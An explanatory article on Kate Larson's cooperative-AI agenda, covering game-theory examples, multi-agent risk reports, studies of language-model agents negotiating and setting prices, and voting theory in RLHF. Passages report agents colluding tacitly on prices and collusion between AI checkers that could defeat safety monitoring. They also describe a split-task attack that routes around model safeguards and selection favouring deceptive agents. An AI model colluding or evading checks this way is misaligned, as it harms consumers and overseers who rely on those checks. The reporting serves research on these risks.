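# Kate Larson on multi-agent systems and the cooperative AI research agenda

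## Kate Larson and the call for a field of cooperative AI

Kate Larson is a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada and a research scientist at Google DeepMind. She studies multi-agent systems, in which the result for each agent depends on what other agents do. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person, an organisation or an AI system. Larson came to the subject from pure mathematics, and in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Larson* (2026) she recalls that she was first drawn in by the idea of thinking formally about groups. Her curriculum vitae lists a mathematics degree from Memorial University of Newfoundland in 1997 and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2004, with a thesis on mechanism design for agents with limited computation. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested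 participants produce a good result. Some of her early papers studied bidders who must use computation to work out what an item is worth to them. She has taught at Waterloo since 2004 and worked at DeepMind since 2019.

Since 2020 she has also been part of a group arguing for a field of cooperative AI, which is AI research meant to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), which has eight authors including Larson, made the case at length. A short commentary in *Nature* followed in May 2021. Four of its six authors, including Larson, had co-written the longer paper. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, was lead author of both. Larson's interviews are better evidence of her own views, because a joint paper does not show who contributed which argument.

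### Solitary machines and zero-sum games

Both papers criticize AI research for having mostly trained machines to act alone or to beat an opponent. AI's most famous multi-agent successes came in chess, Go, StarCraft and two-player poker. These games are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other side's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that two-player zero-sum games are popular partly because they are easy to work with. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategy that limits a player's worst possible loss is also an equilibrium strategy. A computer can find it efficiently, and it guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. These properties do not generally hold in games with mixed motives, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly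 conflict. In the University of Waterloo's *Artificial Intelligence with human understanding* (2022), Larson said that learning to beat an opponent is a start, "but it is not how the world works."

One of the 2020 paper's two pieces of evidence for the imbalance is a map of simple games. It covers every game with two players and two actions each, recording only how each player ranks the four outcomes. This yields 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player makes pure conflict rarer still, because two of the three can usually gain by joining forces, if only against the other one. But the map counts logically possible games, not how often each comes up in life. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare in the real world, but they don't measure it.

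Their other evidence is a citation count. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by the kind of situation they studied, then looked at which kinds each discipline cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), around 10 to 15% of multi-agent citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They describe the keywords as a rough proxy. At least 85% of machine learning's multi-agent citations went to something other than pure conflict, so the count supports a claim of imbalance better than a claim of neglect.

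An imbalance matters more if cooperative skill does not develop on its own as AI improves. The University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) reports their argument that cooperative intelligence probably would not emerge as a by-product of other AI research and needed a science of its own. The 2020 paper adds that timing matters, because cooperation relies on inherited vocabularies, norms and protocols, and early AI systems could lock in bad ones.

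### Four capabilities in four small games

Dafoe and colleagues divide the skills of cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They introduce each skill with a two-player game chosen so that the earlier skills are not enough.

To illustrate the role of understanding, suppose two researchers are choosing between problem C and problem D. One prefers C whatever the other does. The other is happy with either problem as long as they work together. Joint work on C is the best outcome for both and the only equilibrium. But if the flexible researcher doesn't know the colleague's preference, they may guess D and end up working alone, with a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Information about the colleague's preference is enough to prevent this.

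Knowing the payoffs is not enough to secure cooperation in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 0 regardless, and a lone stag hunter loses 1.2. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and stag is worth the risk only to a hunter who thinks the probability that the partner will join in is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. Communication can supply that confidence. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the other's best reply is stag, so the speaker also does best by hunting stag.

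Talk is much less effective in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, they get 1 each, and if neither does, they get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Each would like to announce "I am going straight", and each has a reason to pretend not to hear the other. A commitment helps because it is a credible way for an agent to bind its future action so that others can rely on it. If one driver visibly cannot turn, the other swerves, because swerving yields 0.5 and going straight yields 0.

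The Prisoner's Dilemma is the hardest of the four. The payoffs in the 2020 paper are these, with the row player's first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the two players meet once. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 0 by defecting and −0.5 by cooperating. Defection is better by 0.5 either way, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated. Better understanding does not help, because neither player has misunderstood anything. Promises do not help either, because defection is still the better choice whatever the other player has promised. In the AIhub interview, Larson used this game as her example of agents whose interests favour cooperation but who "just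 can't achieve it in a one-shot interaction."

A conditional commitment fixes this. It binds one player to cooperate if, and only if, the other does. The other player can no longer get 1.5 by defecting, because the first would defect too. The other player now gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so cooperating is better. The commitment must be conditional, because a player who committed to cooperate no matter what would give the other a reason to defect and collect 1.5.

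Conditional commitments are harder to build than unconditional ones because they bind an agent to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. Legal contracts are the familiar way to make them. Dafoe and colleagues also point to the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which US states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same pledge.

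The last capability, institutions, covers the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape agents' actions and their consequences. An institution can change the payoffs directly. With the numbers above, any fine larger than 0.5 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. An institution can also turn a one-off game into a repeated one.

Repetition can sustain cooperation because a player who defects for a gain today loses the benefits of future cooperation. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It may be low because the players are impatient or because they may never meet again. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating earns 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), while a player who defects today earns 1.5 once and 0 ever after.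 Cooperation therefore holds as long as 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1.5, which means δ must be at least 1/3.

The 2020 paper's own example of a strategy that sustains cooperation is the gentler tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The paper describes it as subgame-perfect, meaning that players would want to carry out its punishments if the moment came. With these payoffs, that is true only when δ is exactly 1/3. Above that, a player who has just been cheated does better to forgive than to retaliate, so the threat is not fully credible. The harsh rule avoids this problem, but it needs an open-ended game. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, and therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the first.

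All four games have only two players with two actions each, and real negotiations are seldom that simple. But the sequence works well for telling apart the reasons cooperation fails. The paper acknowledges that the same skills can also be used to exclude, deceive and threaten.

### Where alignment fits

Alignment means making an AI system act as the people it serves intend. Dafoe and colleagues place it largely outside cooperative AI. They call it a "vertical" coordination problem between a machine and its principal, the person it acts for, whose wishes have priority. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" coordination among several principals of equal rank, and it takes the agents' basic preferences as given. A fully aligned machine shares all its principal's interests, so the two have no conflict that a theory of bargaining or trust could help resolve.

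The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates why the vertical and horizontal problems are separated. Suppose two firms each have a perfectly aligned negotiating agent and face the payoffs in the table. If the agents meet only once and have no way to commit, each serves its firm by defecting, and both firms get 0. Solving the vertical problem therefore doesn't solve the horizontal one. Cooperation between machines is also no use to a person whose own machine is pursuing something other than what that person wants.

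The distinction is less sharp in the *Nature* commentary, at least as the university describes it, because the goal there includes AI that aligns fairly with human intentions and values. That may reflect *Nature*'s wider readership more than a change of mind.

### Larson's own account

Shortly after the commentary appeared, Larson explained it in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with Kate Larson about co-operative AI*. She said the picture of AI as a single agent in a non-social environment dates back to the 1950s and made sense then, because learning and decision-making were hard enough without other agents. She argued that machines now had the basic skills and would soon have to use them around people and other machines.

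Larson's example, which she introduced as somewhat speculative, was parking. A car blocks the road while it waits for a space to open. Its driver would gladly let the cars behind go past, provided that none of them takes the space. A self-driving car in this position needs to do more than detect every vehicle around it. It has to recognise what the other drivers want, signal that they may pass, and have some reason to trust them to keep going. This is a commitment problem, because the other drivers lose nothing by promising to keep going, so their promise alone gives little reason to trust them.

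Asked to define cooperation, she replied that this was "actually one of the challenges", and she later called it a vague term that researchers would have to make specific. The joint paper from a few months earlier more confidently describes the problem of improving joint welfare as relatively well defined and unambiguous for any given situation and set of agents. Larson's caution seems more justified. In Chicken, the aim of improving joint welfare clearly rules out the crash. But the payoffs in each of the other three outcomes add up to 2, so among these, one player can do better only if the other does worse. The definition does not settle which driver should give way, which is what the drivers are in conflict about.

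She also expected progress to be hard to measure. Researchers have long tested AI ideas on small games. Zero-sum games come with a ready-made score, but mixed-motive games don't, because a good result depends on the partner. In a stag hunt, for example, hunting hare is sensible if the partner hunts hare and wasteful if the partner hunts stag. A single score for "cooperativeness" will therefore partly reflect the partners an agent was tested with.

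The proposal soon received funding through the Cooperative AI Foundation, which was announced in the *Nature* commentary and began with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* credits the 2020 paper with leading to the foundation's creation. Most of the people who argued for the field also have roles at the foundation, which lists four of the six *Nature* authors as trustees and Larson as an advisor. The foundation's creation shows that the argument persuaded a donor, which is weaker evidence for it than a body of results from researchers uninvolved in the original call.

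### From reinforcement learning to language models

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, reviewed the commentary in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He divided its subject into cooperation between AI systems, between AI systems and people, and between people using AI as a tool. Shah agreed that success in any of the three would make the world better in expectation, and was most positive about AI that promotes cooperation among others.

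Shah's doubt was about the commentary's favoured method for cooperation between AI systems, multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. He found this choice plausible but not obvious, and suggested that it might be better to use human judgments to fine-tune a large language model, already trained on text, to be cooperative.

AI agents that negotiate and make deals in ordinary language are now mostly language models. Larson told AIhub that if anyone had asked her five years earlier whether such good models would exist, she would have said no. She now asks what negotiation means for an agent whose available actions are pieces of text, and how far the older algorithms and models still apply. She still considers multi-agent research underexplored.

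Fine-tuned language models do not reliably cooperate, however. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical agents decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute, at first without a manager or communication. Claude cooperated 100% of the time, Gemini 96%, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. Their developers' efforts to make these models helpful did not determine how they would treat one another. Cooperation also depends on the agents' surroundings. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between teams of agents, in which repeated play combined with rivalry between teams substantially raised cooperation, even in one-off encounters.

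People are a further complication. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had humans and language-model agents negotiate in private while racing towards secret objectives, and found that the humans were significantly less reliable partners than the agents. Earlier research had found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a pattern called the machine penalty.

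Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested whether language models could remove the machine penalty. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner in every round. The two players exchanged non-binding messages before each choice. Some students played other students. The rest played agents built on GPT-4 that were instructed to be selfish, cooperative (to assist the human partner), or fair, which meant balancing their own interest against the common one with a slight lean towards their own.

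Students cooperated with the fair agents about as often as humans did with each other, even when the students knew they were playing a machine. They cooperated significantly less with both the selfish agents and the cooperative ones, even though the cooperative agents consistently kept their promises and the fair agents sometimes broke theirs. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are willing to cooperate with a partner who would withdraw if cheated, and that the fair agents came closest to that pattern.

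That explanation is a hypothesis, and the authors describe their findings as correlational. The participants were mostly university students in one country, and GPT-4 was already an old model when the paper appeared. The lack of a significant difference between fair agents and humans also does not prove that the two are equal.

The result still bears on the 2020 framework, because the design removed most of the usual supports for cooperation. Partners changed every round, so no relationship could build up, and nothing enforced a promise. All three kinds of agent reached agreements with students at least about as often as students did with one another, so communication was not the obstacle. But the students broke their word more often with the obliging agent than with the fair one. Fine-tuning a model to be helpful to its user, the vertical task, may therefore do little to make other people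 willing to cooperate with it.

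## Risks from interacting AI agents

In the 2020 paper, Dafoe and colleagues gave three reasons to worry about agents becoming better at cooperating. The first is that cooperation can harm outsiders, as when criminals use online reputation systems to find partners they can trust.

The second risk is that agents can also use cooperative skills for coercion, which means getting something from another agent through threats or force. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that knows how to sound honest can deceive them. The ability to make binding promises also lets an agent commit to threats. People who know how to design institutions can design them to enforce obedience.

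Third, cooperation often depends on punishment and rivalry. A legal contract works because each party accepts a penalty for breaking it. Competition between groups has also been a major driver of cooperation within them. Training AI agents in rival teams might therefore teach them to cooperate, but it could also teach them to coerce and compete.

### A worked example of collusion

Price fixing is a simple example of cooperation that leaves society worse off. Suppose buyers purchase 10 − P units of a product when the price is P, and each unit costs 2 to make. If competition drives the price down to 2, companies sell 8 units and make no profit. If they all charge 6 instead, they sell 4 units at a profit of 4 each, for a total of 16.

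Buyers benefit by the difference between what a unit is worth to them and what they pay. At a price of 2, that difference is 8 for the buyer who values the good most and falls steadily to 0 over 8 units, for a total of 8 × 8/2 = 32. At a price of 6, the total is 4 × 4/2 = 8, so buyers lose 24. Sellers receive 16 of this, and the other 8 is lost because sellers no longer make four units that were worth more than they cost to make.

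The sellers are in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one another. Two sellers who share the market at a price of 6 earn 8 each per round. Either could undercut the other slightly and earn almost 16 once, but if a permanent price war follows, both then earn nothing. Let δ again measure how much the next round counts. Keeping the price high is profitable if 8/(1 − δ) is at least 16, so δ must be at least 1/2. With n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, so five sellers need a δ of at least 0.8. The patience that sustains useful cooperation can therefore also sustain high prices, even if the sellers never communicate, which economists call tacit collusion.

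### Is more cooperative skill good overall?

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off on the whole. They call this the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" and give three arguments for it.

One argument from Dafoe and colleagues is that cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a "second-order" effect that the benefits will plausibly often outweigh. In the pricing example, however, the sellers gain 16 and the buyers lose 24, so the indirect harm is larger. Sharing cooperative skills widely would help if buyers could organise too, but a few sellers can usually organise more easily than thousands of buyers. The argument works better for cooperation that produces something new, such as joint research. Dafoe and colleagues accept that its strength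 depends on the setting.

They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. If two chess players both train, neither becomes much more likely to win. They suggest that even destructive abilities may cancel out through deterrence, and cite the restraint of leaders with nuclear weapons. But gains cancel out only if both sides improve at about the same rate, and two countries that arm equally still have to pay for the weapons. The nuclear record is also short, given that one failure of deterrence could be catastrophic.

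The last argument is that, historically, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones, as when single cells gave way to multicellular organisms and tribes to states. However, doing better here means surviving and growing, which a state can do by conquering its neighbours. The paper itself suggests that competition between groups drove these transitions, and the losers' welfare should be counted too.

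The hypothesis is most convincing where everyone affected gains the skill, so it offers little reassurance about a period when some people have much better AI agents than others.

### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a much longer treatment of the dangers, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), which sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether society wants them to cooperate. The report has 44 authors. Larson is one of 13 advisers and gave guidance on the sections about conflict and unequal information. According to the report, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

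Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions, like two drivers who swerve to the same side. Conflict occurs when agents with mixed motives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. This broad definition covers overfishing as well as war. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in settings where society wants them to compete.

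Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. They illustrate collusion with German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

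Collusion also threatens some methods for making AI safe. Several proposals use one AI system to check another, and they fail if the two cooperate against the people relying on the check.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may act on the same harmful incentives more effectively.

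### Seven risk factors

The report also identifies seven conditions that make these failures more likely. They can overlap, and the list is not meant to be complete.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | A buyer who cannot check a used car for faults may refuse even a good one. |
| **Network effects** | Errors accumulate as AI systems rewrite one another's news articles. |
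| **Selection pressures** | Developers keep the agents that beat their rivals, which may favour aggressive or deceptive ones. |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | In the 2010 "flash crash", US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as trading algorithms reacted to the market and to one another. |
| **Commitment and trust** | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system promised nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were dead, which left little chance to correct a false alarm. |
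| **Emergent agency** | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules' properties and making chemicals could together design a dangerous compound. |
| **Multi-agent security** | An attacker splits a harmful task between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. In one test, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time and the combination 43%. |

The evidence for these factors is uneven. The flash crash was a real event, but later studies concluded that the algorithms made it worse without causing it. Emergent agency is the only factor without a case study, and Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of it quite speculative.

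"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" includes new experiments for risks that had no suitable existing example. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. A third model described simulated scenes on a two-lane road, and the two driving models chose how to respond. The driving models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for GPT-3.5 models without the special training. The high failure rate is unsurprising, since the researchers had trained the two models on opposite rules. The test illustrates how two systems that each follow sensible rules can fail together, but it does not show how often this would happen on real roads.

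In the news experiment, the researchers took 100 BuzzFeed articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and answered the questions from each new version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Some of this loss may be harmless, because a humorous version can leave out a detail without saying anything false. But checking only a single rewrite would miss most of the loss.

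The report's first recommendation is therefore to test AI systems together as well as alone. The report also recommends secure protocols for interactions between agents, and ways for agents to reward one another for cooperating. Finally, it urges AI researchers to learn from fields with long experience of interacting systems. Financial exchanges, for instance, halt trading when prices move too far too fast.

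The testing proposal is the easiest to act on. Methods for rewarding cooperation had worked mainly with fairly simple reinforcement-learning agents, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no real transfer to language models. In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect such transfer to be difficult. Language models begin with a great deal of knowledge about social behaviour, unlike older learning agents, which started from nothing, so researchers may need different theories and methods.

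### Larson on trust and misunderstanding

In an interview that AIhub published in January 2026, Larson was asked which of the report's risks were most underappreciated. She said there were many and that she was not sure how she would prioritise them.

Larson singled out trust and commitment. One agent can commit to its part of a plan because it trusts another to do the rest, but multi-agent systems do not always have good ways of reasoning about this. She also warned that agents with similar interests can get each other's intentions "a little bit wrong" and end up with a very bad outcome.

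The Stag Hunt fits this warning better than her own example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, where misunderstanding is not the obstacle. Suppose a hunter's partner is ready to go for the stag, but the hunter puts the chance of this at 50%, just below the roughly 55% needed to justify the risk. Because of this modest error in judging the partner's intentions, the hunter goes for a hare. The joint hunt fails, and the partner, left alone with the stag, loses 1.2.

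Larson said such errors could cascade, and could be more serious at scale with AI systems that react very quickly. She called for safeguards but did not specify any. Her answer covered failed cooperation but not collusion.

### Negotiators that miss shared interests

Negotiation experiments support Larson's warning about similar interests. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of language-model agents bargained over several issues at once, and 96.2% reached a deal. But only 0.7% of the deals were efficient, meaning that no change could have helped one side without hurting the other. The average deal wasted 20.5% of the available joint value.

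On one issue both sides wanted the same outcome, yet the agents missed it in 76.6% of deals. Agents that disclosed their interests honestly wasted nearly as much value as those that disclosed them strategically, so deception was not the main cause. The agents did only 3.7 percentage points better than the average of all the deals that both sides would have accepted.

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models can correctly predict what a partner will do and then fail to act on the prediction, so misunderstanding may not be the whole problem.

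More capable models may bargain more efficiently. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining in supply chains. The most capable group of models always reached a deal and fell 1.1 percentage points short of full efficiency, while the least capable group fell 9 points short. As buyers, the stronger models also took more advantage of impatient opponents, so more efficient deals were not necessarily more equal.

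*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gives less reason for optimism. It tested groups of ten copies of the same model in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 achieved 17%. Across eight models, general capability did not predict success. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, and these date from 2025, but the result is evidence against assuming that miscoordination will disappear by itself.

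### Fisheries and rejected rules

Part of the problem in GovSim seems to have been poor foresight rather than selfishness. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to models that could not reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much.

A newer version of the fishery game suggests that foresight is not enough. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents chose their catches, discussed rules, wrote them as short computer programs and voted on them. The rules could fine agents for overfishing, move resources between them or expel a member. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group but voted them down. Letting the models reason for longer helped somewhat, as did giving the group a starting reserve.

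This supports the report's concern about conflict, though some of the votes against proposed rules were not clearly failures to cooperate. In the harshest version, the fishery could not feed all five agents, and some of the rejected rules would have expelled members.

### How fragile is collusion?

Laboratory studies have repeatedly found that language-model agents can keep prices high without an agreement. The most serious challenge to these results is that the sellers are usually near-identical, while real firms differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such differences with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each agent set a price in every round and saw its own sales and profit, but did not know how demand worked. The researchers varied the agents' patience by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

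| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, as did adding a fourth or fifth competitor. This is consistent with the theory behind the pricing example, in which an impatient seller has more reason to undercut and collusion requires more patience with each extra seller.

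There were important exceptions, however. Three sellers raised prices more than two did. Pairing a large model with a small one barely helped buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Competition among a few firms with different models might therefore do little to protect consumers. More encouragingly, Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion.

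Two other studies suggest that collusion is more robust than it may seem. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), small reasoning models learned to collude even though they began by expecting prices near the competitive level. Random noise in the market did not stop the collusion and, if anything, made it worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically improving the agents' instructions made collusion more stable, and that the collusion carried over to markets the agents had not seen. This is the kind of selection pressure Hammond and colleagues describe, because a firm that tunes its agent for profit could get collusion without asking for it.

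### From laboratory games to real deals

A broader objection is that laboratory games may be a poor guide to deployed systems. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites research in which changing the story presented with a game greatly changed a model's strategy, even though the payoffs stayed the same. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that letting agents communicate reduced conflict by 22.5 percentage points, but is cautious about applying its results elsewhere because the agents' behaviour reflects their training and instructions. If wording matters this much, the exact failure rates in such experiments are poor forecasts. The experiments are more useful for showing that a failure can happen and which conditions make it more or less likely.

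The petrol station evidence partly answers this objection, because it shows higher margins in a real market. But the stations used older pricing algorithms, and margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted them, as Keppo and colleagues point out. That fits their finding that differences between sellers hinder collusion. They also found that language-model pricing is too recent for large-scale public data to exist.

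Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested language-model agents in conditions closer to real use. For one week, Claude agents bought and sold goods on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and that the deals were worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. Some employees had the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

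This trial was small, involved only colleagues, and did not test whether agents would collude over time. But it bears on the hope in the 2020 paper that gains in the ability to take from others will cancel out. Those gains cannot cancel out if one side has the better agent, and people who do not notice that they are losing have little reason to get a better one.

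## Voting theory in AI alignment and evaluation

A general-purpose language model serves many people who disagree, so its developers have to combine those people's preferences, even if they don't think of this as voting. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective choice. Larson has published on it for more than a decade, and since 2023 she and colleagues at Google DeepMind have applied it to training models on human judgments and to ranking AI systems.

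### How a model learns from comparisons

The standard way to tune a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which can score any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person picks the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Each answer gets only one score, so the formula treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared opinion.

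Suppose 55 people rank A over B over C, and 45 rank B over C over A. A beats each rival by 55 to 45, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that wins every head-to-head vote. Yet the scores that best fit these people's choices put B first:

| Comparison | Actual result | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 55% | 37% |
| A chosen over C | 55% | 73% |
| B chosen over C | 100% | 82% |

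If developers sample every pair equally often, the best fit gives each answer the correct average win rate, even though it mispredicts individual contests. A wins 55% of its comparisons. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 72.5%. A higher score raises an answer's predicted win rate against every rival, so the answer with the highest average, B, must get the highest score.

Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that training on comparisons implements this rule, assuming unlimited data. The ranking also depends on how the comparisons are sampled. If nearly all of them were between A and B, A would come out ahead.

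Everyone ranks C below B, yet removing C makes A win instead of B. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the choice between two options should not depend on a third. As Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computational Social Choice*, it also lets people manipulate the method by cloning, which means adding near-copies of an option.

Arrow's theorem of 1950 shows that when people rank three or more options, no deterministic rule for combining their rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, respect every unanimous preference and avoid making one person a dictator.

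RLHF can also violate unanimity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score an answer as a weighted sum of its features. Fitting such a model in the usual way can rank one answer above another that every voter prefers. The Borda count never does this, so the failure comes from restricting scores to a weighted sum of features.

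### Choosing by lottery

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), which Larson co-wrote with three others, proposes a rule that uses chance, the maximal lottery. The margin of one option over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A lottery gives each option x a probability p(x). It is maximal if, against every rival y, the sum over all x of p(x) × margin(x, y) is at least zero. This means that, on balance, people prefer no other option or lottery to it.

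With the 55 and 45 voters, the maximal lottery puts all its weight on A. A beats both B and C by 10 points, so any lottery that gives B or C some weight loses to A.

Suppose three equal groups rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. The only maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance. Against A, its chance of drawing C, which beats A, offsets its equal chance of drawing B, which loses to A. No set of scores can represent the cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

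Brandl and Brandt proved in 2020 that maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries, given some technical assumptions about how people compare gambles. Arrow's theorem covers rules without chance, so the two results are consistent.

Developers can train a language model to follow such a lottery through a game in which two players each propose an answer. A randomly chosen person picks the answer they prefer, and its proposer wins. This is a zero-sum game, a kind that researchers relied on too much, according to the cooperative AI papers. Its equilibrium strategy is a maximal lottery. Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a method from 2023, trains models to play almost exactly this game, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that its solution is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random. *AI Alignment From Social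 Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that this result holds when the list of answers is finite and there is no penalty for straying from the original model, though developers normally include such a penalty.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also ran experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. They asked it for its favourite colour, and trained one copy with RLHF and another with a game-based method, using 2,048 artificial comparisons from each of several invented populations.

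| Invented population | RLHF | Game-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | Always green | About a third each |

The results match the theory, including the switch from blue to red when green becomes available. But a choice among three words is far simpler than a choice among essays. The game-based method also used the vote shares for each pair of colours directly, whereas RLHF had to learn a reward model. For long answers, such shares are rarely available, so developers would have to train a model to predict them.

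It is also uncertain how often RLHF overrides majorities in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows the majority when only one person labels each comparison. The colour experiments, by contrast, had roughly 680 judgments per pair.

A language model can produce so many different answers that no single answer is likely to beat all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that a good method can instead aim for the Smith set, the smallest group of options whose members each beat every option outside it. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, this might be a group of good summaries with no clear favourite.

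### Is the majority's choice the better one?

Everyone ranks B first or second, while 45 people rank A last, which weakens the case for A. Suppose the 55 people who rank A first value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the other 45 value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average value is then 0.55 for A and 0.945 for B. The maximal lottery still chooses A because a majority prefers it to B, even though that preference is slight and the minority's preference for B is strong.

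But different values can produce the same rankings. If the 55 value B at 0.1, and the 45 value C at 0.95 and A at 0.9, the average is 0.955 for A and 0.505 for B. A method that uses only rankings gives the same result in both cases.

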